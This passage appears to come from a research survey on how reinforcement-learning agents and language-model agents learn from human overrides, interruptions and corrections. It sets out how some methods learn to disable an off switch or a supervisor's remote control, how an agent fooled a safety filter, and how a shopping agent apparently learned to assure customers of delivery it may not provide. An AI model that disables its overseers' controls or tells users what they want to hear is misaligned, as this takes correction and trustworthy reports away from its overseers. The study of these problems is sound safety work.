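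Silence is harder to interpret than a takeover, because it may mean that nobody is looking. Suppose the robot makes a mistake at 10% of junctions, and an attentive supervisor would catch every one. If she watches all the time, her silence means the robot was right. If she watches only half the time, the robot is wrong at 5.3% of the junctions where she does nothing. That is about half the overall rate, but a method that labels every step without a takeover as good enough will include these mistakes.

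Even people who are paying attention miss things. In Peng and colleagues' keyboard experiment, the simulated cars crashed an average of 77 times during training, although a person was ready to take over throughout. Peng and colleagues list continuous attention as an assumption of their method, and Spencer and colleagues also note that supervising requires alertness. A designer could stop treating silence as approval whenever the supervisor has looked away or has not touched the controls for a long time. A more cautious approach, used in TAMER, is to learn nothing from silence.

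A robot's behaviour affects how well people can supervise it. Many learning systems explore by adding random variation to their actions. Participants told Peng and colleagues that this variation made the car swerve unpredictably and was tiring to monitor. In one simulator, a version with random variation succeeded in 20% of test runs, compared with 73% for the version without it. The two versions used different learning algorithms, so the strain on the supervisors was probably not the only cause of the gap.

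People also take over for reasons unrelated to mistakes. A nurse may move the robot aside to let a bed through, or a technician may drive it to a charger at the end of a shift. RLIF would penalise whatever the robot did just before the takeover, even if it was driving perfectly. A second button for such cases would let the system keep the person's actions without the penalty, but people would have to remember to use it.

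Finally, supervisors have different standards. If one steps in when the robot is a metre from a wall and another waits until it is 20 centimetres away, the same driving earns a penalty on one shift and none on the next. Singh and colleagues warn that their gate may vary with the person who trained it. Spencer and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each supervisor. The robot could then learn from both without treating the stricter supervisor's takeovers as evidence that its driving had got worse.

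## What overrides teach an agent about being overridden

A supervisor who overrides a robot changes the experience it learns from. Suppose she sends the hospital robot back to the pharmacy on half of its trips past the nurses' station. If the robot keeps learning, it may go on choosing that corridor as if she never stepped in. It may learn to avoid her by taking another route or interfering with her remote control. Or, if she usually steps in to prevent an accident, it may come to rely on her and drive dangerously when she is gone.

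Ratings don't raise this problem in the same form, because a robot that receives only ratings always carries out the action it chose. It might still learn to influence the person who rates it.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains when the robot goes out, and a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Leaving aside travel time, this lowers the average reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay in and sort boxes, even though its designers consider carrying more important. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

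They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. During an interruption, the robot follows a separate policy, such as "stop" or "back away from the edge". The probability that it executes action a in state s is then

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) indicates whether an interruption should start in state s, and θ, between 0 and 1, sets how reliably the interruption takes effect. A learning agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

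Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, already has this property. Sarsa, another standard method, lacks it but needs only a small change to gain it.

### A decision process with replaced actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this result to many other kinds of override. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent executes whatever its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt add one component:

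P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action a in state s, given its policy π

A modified-action Markov decision process has the same states, actions, rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities as an ordinary Markov decision process. It reduces to the ordinary one if P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s).

P_A can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the action it proposes. The model therefore covers a supervisor who takes over, a rule that bans certain actions, and a worn motor that turns "left" into "straight on". It also covers an inspector who examines a robot's neural network before deciding whether to let the robot move.

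### Why learning methods respond differently

Suppose the robot executes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Each of three learning methods then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q in s′
- Virtual Sarsa: r + γ × the Q of an action drawn from the robot's own policy in s′
- Empirical Sarsa: r + γ × the Q of the action the robot actually executes in s′

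In every case, a is the executed action. If the supervisor replaces "drive on" with "turn back", the outcome counts towards the value of turning back.

The Q-learning target doesn't include P_A, so the values converge to those of the ordinary process, in which nobody replaces the agent's actions. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values because its policy increasingly picks the action with the highest Q. Empirical Sarsa uses whatever action the supervisor made the robot take next, so a likely override lowers the value of the actions that lead to it.

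A fourth approach, direct reward maximisation, tests whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies work this way, repeatedly varying a policy and selecting the best variants. They account for every override, because every override affects the total reward.

Suppose the robot can take a long corridor, which has an action value of 7, or a short one past the nurses' station. At the station, driving on at full speed is worth 10, driving on slowly is worth 8 and turning back is worth 2. The supervisor replaces "full speed" with "turn back" half the time, but never interferes with slow driving. The robot gets no reward on the way to the station, and γ is 0.9.

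| Method | Value it gives the short corridor | Corridor it takes | What it proposes at the station | What it earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Short | Full speed | 5.4 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.9 × (10 + 2)/2 = 5.4 | Long | Full speed | 7 |
| Direct reward maximisation | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | Short | Slow driving | 7.2 |

Empirical Sarsa takes later overrides into account but not the current one. The robot avoids the station, but if it ends up there, it still proposes full speed, because the value of 10 comes only from the times it actually drove on at full speed.

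Direct reward maximisation does best here and finds the slow driving that the supervisor presumably wanted. But it would also find less welcome solutions. If the robot could disable her remote control, the short corridor would be worth 9. Direct reward maximisation would therefore disable it if the penalty for doing so were less than 1.8, and empirical Sarsa would if the penalty were less than 2. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa already value the corridor at 9, so they would leave the remote control alone even if the penalty were close to zero.

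Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. An adversarial state incentive favours moving to situations where overrides are less of a constraint, for example by hiding or by disabling a switch. An adversarial policy incentive favours changing what the policy proposes so that it doesn't trigger an override. Empirical Sarsa has only the first, direct reward maximisation has both, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither. (The slow driving also counts as a response to the second incentive, so "adversarial" behaviour isn't always harmful.)

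Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is an on-policy method, meaning it learns about the policy the agent is following. This is a counterexample to researchers' earlier suspicion that a method's response to overrides depends on whether it is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa makes the same change to Sarsa that Orseau and Armstrong had proposed, using a proposed action in the target instead of the executed one.

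### Why the proofs need overrides to fail

The convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. If a supervisor always stops the robot at the top of a staircase, it never takes the step that would make it fall, so it never learns the value of that step.

For this reason, Orseau and Armstrong keep θ below 1 during learning and let it approach 1 over time. One schedule that satisfies their proof is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, an interruption has a 14% chance of not taking effect on step 1,000 and a 7% chance on step 1,000,000. With c = 0.1, the chance on step 1,000,000 is 0.7%. The robot draws again at every step, so holding the button down soon works, but near a staircase one missed interruption may be enough for the robot to fall. Whether θ can rise faster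 without losing the guarantee is an open question.

The same gap in experience can make a robot rely on its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt mention a self-driving car whose supervisor keeps it on the road during training but won't be there afterwards. If she corrects every dangerous turn, the car's data contain no crashes. Q-learning doesn't solve this by itself, because it can't correct the value of a turn that the car never completes. The designer has to supply the missing experience another way, such as through simulation.

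Reliance on an override matters less if the override stays in place after training. In the first version of Lin and colleagues' system, software calculates an intervention score for the robot's current action. Even after training, the robot executes a recovery action whenever the score reaches a fixed threshold. A policy that depends on this help can work well, but only with that software.

### The off switch and the whisky

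Langlois and Everitt compared the methods on two small grids adapted from an existing set of safety tests. In the first, an agent has to pass through a square to reach a goal, and a supervisor stops it there half the time. Once stopped, it can't move for the rest of the attempt. The agent can prevent this by first going to a button that disables the off switch.

In the second grid, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and its goal. Drinking it brings a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid to four squares by two to make learning easier. They also biased the random actions away from the goal, since random movement does less harm on a small grid.

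| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the methods did what a designer would want on both grids, which is to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky.

The paper's main text gives 100 million training steps and 15 runs per method, but its appendix gives 10 million steps and 10 runs. According to the appendix, all the runs of a given method ended with the same behaviour. However, individual Virtual Sarsa runs on the off-switch grid switched between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed learning rate they used on that grid.

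In a third experiment, which ran each method 100 times for 10 million steps, a supervisor judged the agent partly by simulating its behaviour. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited a flaw in the reward function outside it. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned less but exploited the flaw openly. Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because the supervisor can then see that the reward function needs fixing.

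### Recording both actions

The two grids show a trade-off. The learning method treats a supervisor's override and the effects of whisky alike, as changes to the agent's action, so if it ignores one, it also ignores the other. A hospital robot trained with Q-learning would leave its supervisor's remote control alone, but it would also fail to avoid a wet floor that damages its steering.

Designers can avoid this by choosing which action the method learns from. If the whisky grid's log records the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the random movements as part of the environment, like a slippery floor. It then learns that every action works badly after drinking, so the agent avoids the bottle.

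In the nurses' station example, crediting the outcome to the proposed action would lower the value of "full speed" from 10 to 6, the average of 10 and 2. A Q-learning agent would then propose slow driving and gain an incentive to disable the remote control, just like an agent that maximises reward directly.

A designer who wants the robot to ignore its supervisor's overrides but avoid damage therefore has to treat the two differently:

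| Event | Proposed action | Executed action | Action that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor sends the robot back | Drive on | Turn back | Turn back (executed) |
| A damaged motor fails to turn the robot | Turn left | Go straight on | Turn left (proposed) |

This is possible only if the log contains both actions and the reason they differ, and if the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state. Langlois and Everitt point out that a modification based on the agent's behaviour elsewhere, such as in a simulation, can't be treated as a property of the environment in this way.

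*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots that learn, recommends similar records for practical reasons. It recommends that logs separate the periods before, during and after a takeover, and include what triggered the takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. In one example, a robot fails to grasp a mug, an operator corrects its movement, and the robot then finishes the task alone. If the log contains only the executed actions and the final success, the robot appears to have managed without help.

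One survey with the main title *Physical AI* also recommends recording the purpose of a correction. An operator who pulls the robot's arm back to protect a glass is teaching something different from one who shows it how to pick the glass up. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), includes a field for events such as contact or intervention. That field shows that someone stepped in, but a learning method also needs information about what the robot would have done otherwise.

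Software can change a robot's actions too. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of systems that check actions before a robot carries them out, calls for records of why a system allowed, modified, blocked or escalated each one. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a failure came from the robot's perception, its reasoning, the safety check, the controller or the environment. A designer could also use these records to tell which row of the table above applies.

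### Indifference and punishment

Q-learning ignores the fact that a supervisor replaced an action, but it does learn from a penalty for the replacement. If a designer subtracts 1 from the reward for every takeover, as RLIF does, and the supervisor takes over on half of the trips past the nurses' station, the penalty averages 0.5 per trip. The robot can then get more reward by preventing takeovers, either by driving better or by disabling the remote control.

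The proofs of safe interruptibility don't rule this out, because they concern what the robot learns from a reward for the task. Once the reward depends on interruptions, the best policy "without interruptions" is no longer the one the designer intended.

Even a robot that can't interfere with its supervisor may avoid takeovers in useless ways. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor pressed an emergency stop if the craft descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the spacecraft learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

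Pronovost and colleagues explain this by looking at the set of policies that minimise interventions. If the supervisor steps in whenever the agent departs from the best action, the set contains only the best policy. If she steps in only for one bad action in one state, the set contains a great many policies, most of which may be useless. RLIF's only basis for choosing among them is a general preference for varied actions.

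Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from an earlier policy π₀, which may come from copying demonstrations. It then maximises

Σ γ^t × (−φ(s, a) − ω × the divergence of π from π₀ in state s)

Here φ(s, a) is the probability of an intervention, and ω sets the penalty for departing from the earlier policy. When ω is very small, this amounts to ruling out any action that leads to interventions and giving every other action a reward of log π₀(a | s). If the old policy left the pharmacy with probability 0.8 and waited with probability 0.2, leaving gets −0.22 and waiting gets −1.61, which gives the robot an incentive to set off on its delivery.

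RIFT did better than RLIF in simulations of the spacecraft, a two-legged walker and a running robot, especially when interventions carried little information about the task and the earlier policy was good. It also did better when interventions were delayed. But the earlier policy has to contain information about the task. RIFT barely changed the performance of a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded almost half the time. All the supervisors were simulated.

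RIFT still penalises interventions, so it doesn't make the agent indifferent to them, but it may discourage sabotage. If the old policy almost never touched the off switch, disabling the switch would bring a large penalty for departing from that policy, and the robot would do better to avoid takeovers by driving well, if it can.

Penalizing an agent for being overridden is less risky when the agent cannot affect the mechanism that overrides it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) tested automatic checks that prevent unsafe actions on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Replacing unsafe actions with safe ones gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty each time the check intervened improved training further. An agent that can only balance a pendulum cannot switch off the check, so it can avoid the penalty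 only by proposing actions that pass.

A human supervisor is easier to evade, because she can look away, lose her connection or give up. Gao and colleagues note that a robot isn't necessarily improving when interventions fall, since its failures may be rising. A designer who uses interventions as a penalty therefore needs to measure separately whether the robot completes its task.

Another option is to shorten the period over which the agent plans. *MONA* (2025) describes training an agent to optimise only the immediate result of each action, including approval from an overseer who is supposed to consider the long-term consequences. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only those that directly follow its action.

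A MONA agent would gain nothing by disabling a switch now to prevent an override ten steps later, unless the overseer approved of disabling it. The basic version of TAMER has a similar advantage because it ignores future ratings.

### Beyond small tables

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that store a separate value for every action in every state. A neural network shares what it learns between states, so an override in one corridor can change the robot's behaviour in another, and the proofs don't apply. Even for agents that store separate values, Langlois and Everitt's result for empirical Sarsa is limited, because some problems have no stable solution. In one of their examples, the supervisor intervenes only if the agent is certain to pick a particular action. That action is best while the agent sometimes picks another one, but not once the agent always picks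 it.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved that a weaker form of safe interruptibility holds for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning action values, can easily be made safely interruptible.

This gap matters because reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses such methods. Langlois and Everitt tried a simple one, REINFORCE, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to execute actions the policy gave a low probability. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always proposed the first action and earned −0.46 on average, while evolution strategies exploited the reversal and earned 0.55.

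REINFORCE divided its proposals about equally between the first two actions and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification nor used it well. A likely reason is that REINFORCE makes an action less probable after a bad result, but here the environment executed the third action more often the less the policy proposed it. Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation to future work.

Some evidence suggests that neural networks can learn to get around an override. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a trained filter blocked dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled it. A filter that keeps learning might adapt, but it would be harder to analyse. Langlois and Everitt treat P_A as fixed, but in the newer system by Lin and colleagues it keeps changing, because the software that overrides the robot is trained at the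 same time as the robot's policy.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more broadly that a capable agent, whatever its goal, has an incentive to change people's ability to enforce their wishes if that ability stands in the way of the goal. The paper also cites proofs by Everitt and colleagues that some designs remove the incentive to tamper with a reward. The Q-learning result on the off-switch grid is another reason not to treat resistance as inevitable, because the trained agent left the switch alone even though disabling it would have earned more reward. But the grid was tiny, and the newer work discussed here doesn't repeat the comparison on a large model.

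Overrides can also affect a robot's training long after they happen. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes that occur before an agent settles on its policy, which the agent can adapt to, from changes that occur afterwards. A delivery robot with a fixed policy won't learn to avoid its supervisor, however often she stops it. But if its manufacturer trains the next version on a year of logs, the training process can adapt to her overrides, and the new robot may avoid the nurses' station from its first day.

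## Commands in what users write to language-model agents

People who work with software agents usually correct them in ordinary sentences. Suppose a pharmacist asks a language-model agent to add a delivery to the hospital robot's schedule. The agent overwrites the existing schedule without opening it, which erases that morning's other deliveries. She replies, "you should have checked the file first". She rates the last step as a mistake and also names the step the agent should have taken, and that second part of her reply is the directive signal.

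An agent can act on a user's correction straight away, because the correction becomes part of the conversation the model reads before its next step. When the conversation ends, the correction is lost unless someone stores it or trains the model on it.

### Why a single score loses the command

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives a probability to every token that could come next. Much of the reinforcement learning for these models gives one score to a whole answer. A score of −1 makes every token in the answer less likely, including the sensible ones, and gives no information about what should replace them.

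The lost probability goes mostly to whatever else the agent already tended to do. Suppose the agent overwrites the schedule 70% of the time, asks the pharmacist what is in it 20% of the time, and opens the file 10% of the time. After one simple training update with a score of −1 for overwriting, these become 59%, 28% and 13%. Asking gains more than opening because it started higher, even though the pharmacist told the agent to open the file. If she only ever punishes overwriting, asking will stay ahead of opening.

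Commands have the greatest advantage over ratings when there are many options, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

### From a reply to a training signal

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from both parts of such replies while people use the agent. It works with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The assistant's language model runs on a server, which answers requests and collects what comes back after each answer, either a user's reply or the output of a software tool, such as an error message that points to a faulty line.

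A second model, the judge, reads the agent's answer and the reaction to it. It votes +1 if the answer did what the user wanted, −1 if it didn't, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. The system can collect several votes and take the majority. The judge is told to vote −1 whenever the user requests a change or repeats or rephrases the original request. This rule mislabels some good work. If the pharmacist is happy with the schedule but then asks for larger type, the agent still gets −1.

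The judge also decides whether the reaction contains information that could have improved the answer. If it does, as in "You should have checked the file first," the judge condenses that information into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Open the existing schedule before writing to it." Otherwise, as with "Thanks, looks good," the reaction produces only a vote.

The system then adds the hint to the original prompt. The same model acts as the teacher when its prompt includes the hint and as the student when it doesn't. The teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Researchers call this on-policy distillation. As in DAgger, the learner gets labels for situations it reached by itself.

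Finally, the system adds the two training losses for each token:

L = w_vote × L_vote + w_hint × L_hint

Both weights are 1 by default. L_vote is a standard reinforcement learning loss. Such losses often compare several answers to the same prompt, but a live user reacts to only one, so the vote serves as the score for every token in the answer. L_hint is zero if there is no hint. The judge and the training program run separately from the model that serves users, so nobody waits while the system learns.

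### Choosing a hint and limiting its effect

At each point in the answer, the hint loss covers only the student's k most probable tokens, with k set to 4 in the main experiments. It gives each of them, v, an advantage:

A(v) = w(v) × clip(log π_teacher(v) − log π_student(v), −C, C)

Here w(v) is the student's probability for the token, rescaled so that the four add up to 1. The clip function limits each difference to between −C and C. A positive advantage pushes a token's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. But because all the probabilities must add up to 1, a token with a slightly negative advantage can still gain if another token loses much more. A further limit, common in reinforcement learning, removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% or lower it by more than 20% in one round.

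Suppose the hint makes the teacher open the file 80% of the time, ask 10% of the time and overwrite 10% of the time. If each choice is a single token and C is 1, the advantages are 0.10 for opening, −0.14 for asking and −0.70 for overwriting.

| First step | Before training | After one score of −1 | After one update from the hint | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the file | 70% | 59% | 65% | 10% |
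| Ask what is in it | 20% | 28% | 22% | 10% |
| Open the file | 10% | 13% | 13% | 80% |

The update from the hint slightly raises the probability of asking, despite its negative advantage, because it pushes overwriting down much more strongly. One update of either kind raises the probability of opening the file by about the same amount. The two kinds differ when repeated, because further updates from the hint move the student towards the teacher's 80%.

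The weights w(v) also make the method slow to teach anything the agent rarely considers. If opening the file is not among the agent's four most probable tokens, the hint does not directly change that token's probability. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent needed about 20 sessions to learn its users' preferences with k = 2, 10.3 with k = 4 and 9.8 with k = 20, so four tokens worked almost as well as 20 for those preferences.

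The judge writes three hints for each correction. For each hint, the system counts how many of the student's four most probable tokens are also among the teacher's top four, and adds up the counts over the whole answer. It keeps the hint with the highest total. This rule avoids teachers that make training unstable by favouring tokens the student would almost never write.

However, a hint that had no effect on the model would get a perfect total, since it would leave the top four unchanged. The rule therefore depends on the judge having already rejected useless hints. With a larger model, the agent needed 12.5 sessions when hints were chosen this way and 16.1 when they were chosen at random. It needed 15.8 with votes and no hints, so randomly chosen hints added nothing.

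Clipping matters because a hint can greatly change the probability of a few tokens. In a separate experiment on maths problems with software tools, answers kept getting longer during training. By the end, half of them hit the length limit without clipping, while a fifth did with clipping.

### Three simulated users

The main test had three users, all played by the language model Qwen3-32B. A student wanted help with maths homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers used simple rules to check whether responses met these preferences. For example, the student's answers could not contain bold text or numbered lists, and the grading had to be at least 100 tokens long.

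Each session began with a fixed message that left out the preference, so the agent's first answer could satisfy the preference only if the agent had learned it from earlier sessions. The researchers counted the sessions until the first answer was right in three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five trials. Mem0 and Cognee store information from past conversations for the model to read later and leave the model itself unchanged.

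| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly beat either one alone. Votes also did much better than hints, which is more surprising. Hints are less frequent, since many replies contain no correction, but the choice of preferences probably mattered too. Whether an answer is long enough and whether it contains bold text are both yes-or-no questions, so a rating is as informative as a command. A preference with many possible alternatives, such as which file to consult, would be a better test of what hints add.

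The figure of 10.3 sessions also depends on users sharing a model. If it is a count per user, as the setup suggests, the shared model had learned from about 31 sessions in total by then. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences were related, so learning one helped with the others. For a single user, the combined method took as long as the memory systems, but unlike them, it doesn't lengthen the prompt.

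Simulated users may also be easier to learn from than real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with people who had used a chatbot for coding or writing. A language model described each user's behavior, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

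On coding, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411. Simulators resembled people more in what they requested than in how they communicated, which matters for a system that has to recognise a complaint from its wording. Mehri and colleagues did not test Qwen3-32B, but none of the simulators they tested came close to the real users.

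The paper also describes the simulated student inconsistently. In the main text, the student wants to hide the AI's help, but the instructions in the appendix forbid asking for this and tell the student to request clear, natural explanations. If the experiment used those instructions, the student's complaints were only loosely connected to the rule that decided success.

### Using the reply itself as the hint

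OpenClaw-RL builds on self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. Hübotter and colleagues introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) earlier in 2026. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied it to ordinary conversations without a judge, votes or written hints. They put the user's next message into the prompt, label it as a future message, and tell the model to use it as a guide. Each token y_i in the original answer then gets the advantage

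A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, and o is the user's next message. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. The explanation is less probable given the objection, so training discourages its tokens.

The method relies on the model treating the message as a request. If the model instead predicted which answer came before the message, "I said yes or no only" would make a long answer more probable, because people make that complaint after getting long answers. The instruction to use the message as a guide is meant to prevent this.

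A system without the judge is simpler and can still ignore some irrelevant replies. When the researchers followed a request for an email with an unrelated arithmetic question, the advantages were close to zero. A written hint, however, lets a person see what the system is about to teach.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, selected because they were likely to contain feedback. The answers in these conversations came from earlier models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five measures. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate in a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on helpfulness, going from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to copy the recorded answers,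 its win rate fell to 18.9%, so the useful information was in the users' reactions rather than the answers.

With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on helpfulness and following instructions, but its maths and coding score fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

In a separate experiment with simulated users, this kind of training changed a model quickly. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a grader preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. The researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted to the new one. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, played both the user and the grader, so these win rates may not carry over to people.

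### What shoppers ask for

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. Its method, LOFA, first trains the agent by reinforcement learning to give a high rank in its recommendations to the product the customer eventually bought. It then uses distillation to learn from what customers wrote during the conversation. The teacher sees the customer's next message, along with a label for the type of feedback and a short explanation of what went wrong, both written by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

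The labels divide directive feedback into four types. LOFA discards a fifth type, in which the customer changes the subject or gives up, because it provides little information about the recommendation. In tests of the agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 checked whether the agent's new answer to the customer's original request resolved the problem revealed by the customer's next message.

| Type of feedback | What the customer does | Share of 8,249 examples | Resolved before training | Resolved after full training |
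|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit deduction | Adds a requirement that the agent could have worked out | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Pure negative feedback | Rejects the suggestions without saying what would be better | 24% | 78% | 80% |
| Explicit criticism | Points out that the agent ignored a stated requirement | 8% | 52% | 57% |
| Comparative preference | Compares products in a way that shows what matters | 2% | 35% | 47% |

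Customers rarely told the agent outright that it had ignored a requirement. Most of the directive signal came from new requirements that a model judged the agent should have guessed. Pure negative feedback is closer to a rating than to a command, and it can include silence. In one example, a customer neither replied nor bought anything, and the researchers counted this as a complete rejection, though the customer may have bought the item elsewhere or been interrupted.

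The two training stages had different effects. Distillation alone raised the share of cases in which the agent ranked the purchased product first from 27% to 28%, while learning from purchases raised it to 41%. Distillation alone raised the overall share of resolved problems from about 54% to 60.1%, and adding the purchase stage brought it to 60.2%, a difference of one test case out of 812. The gain for comparative preferences is also uncertain, because there were only 17 test cases.

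The agent did best on pure negative feedback before and after training, although Zhang and colleagues call it the hardest type. When a customer gives no reason, almost any reasonable change may satisfy the judge.

One of the paper's examples raises a more serious doubt. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, but the original agent offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained agent also recommended sets from the same two brands but assured the customer about express delivery, and the judge marked the problem as resolved. If these were the same products, the agent had learned to say what the customer wanted to hear. All the tests used recorded conversations, so they don't show whether real customers would have been more satisfied or bought more.

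### How often users object, and how directly they ask

Objections seem to be common when people use agents at work. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) reports how senior software engineers at the company reacted to a coding assistant. A judge model labelled more than half a million exchanges. Excluding messages that set the initial task, 20.0% of user messages were negative about the assistant's previous work, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral. More than half of the negative messages concerned errors in carrying out the task, and another fifth concerned misunderstandings.

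This is almost the reverse of Sophie's kitchen, where about 70% of the rewards were positive. Participants there had come to train a robot. The engineers had work to do and usually went on to their next request when the assistant got something right, so a neutral message in such logs often means the work was acceptable. The figures measure objections made after the assistant had finished a turn, so they don't show how often people stop an agent partway through one.

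The Qwen Team trained a model only on whether each user reaction was positive or negative, ignoring any directions the reaction contained. The best method raised the model's success rate on an internal coding test from 14.8% with ordinary copying to 28.1%. A simpler method gave less weight to work that users had criticised, and its results depended heavily on the size of the reduction. A slight reduction helped, but discarding the criticised work completely gave worse results than copying everything, which suggests that even rejected answers contain a good deal worth learning.

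A system has to recognise the directive signal before it can also use it, and users increasingly don't state the action they want. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, analysed 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025. The share of directives (messages that asked for information or a task) with a direct form fell from 65.7% to 58.3%.

"Direct" here includes questions such as "who wrote this song" as well as orders. Orders with an imperative verb, such as "translate the song", fell from 34.1% of directives to 28.0%, while questions for information hardly changed. People more often wrote fragments ("to English") or pasted text with no instruction.

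Among requests for a task, the share that named the action fell even more, from 62.9% to 48.0%. Later messages can rely on earlier ones, which explains part of the drop, but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%. A pasted schedule with no comment may mean "check this", "replace the old one" or "use the same layout". The agent has to infer the command before it can follow it, and a judge that writes hints has to make the same inference.

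The study covered only conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. The people using ChatGPT in 2025 were also not the same group as in 2023, so the change may reflect new users as well as new habits. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend, towards more explicit instructions, in a preliminary look at a forum where people discuss how to write prompts.

### Obeying now or changing the model

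When the pharmacist says "you should have checked the file first" and the agent opens the file, her command affects one conversation. She can see the result and take the command back. Training on the same reply changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour in every conversation. The command then affects later conversations where nobody gave it, possibly with other users, and deleting her message doesn't undo the change. The robot experiments described earlier showed how hard it is to remove one person's influence after others have trained the same policy.

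A memory system lies between the two. It can keep a note such as "this user wants existing files checked first" and show it to the model only when that user is present. If the note is stored as readable text, the user can inspect or delete it. The memory systems matched OpenClaw-RL when each user had a separate model, so speed alone doesn't justify changing the weights for one person's preferences.

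Users also rarely say how widely a correction applies. Checking a file before overwriting it is good advice almost everywhere, but "stop asking me to confirm" may be reasonable from one experienced pharmacist and dangerous as a rule for a whole hospital. In OpenClaw-RL's shared test, the three users had different tasks, so the model could learn each preference without contradicting another. If two users with opposite preferences shared a model for the same task, their corrections could shift its behavior back and forth, much as the reversed preference did in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment.

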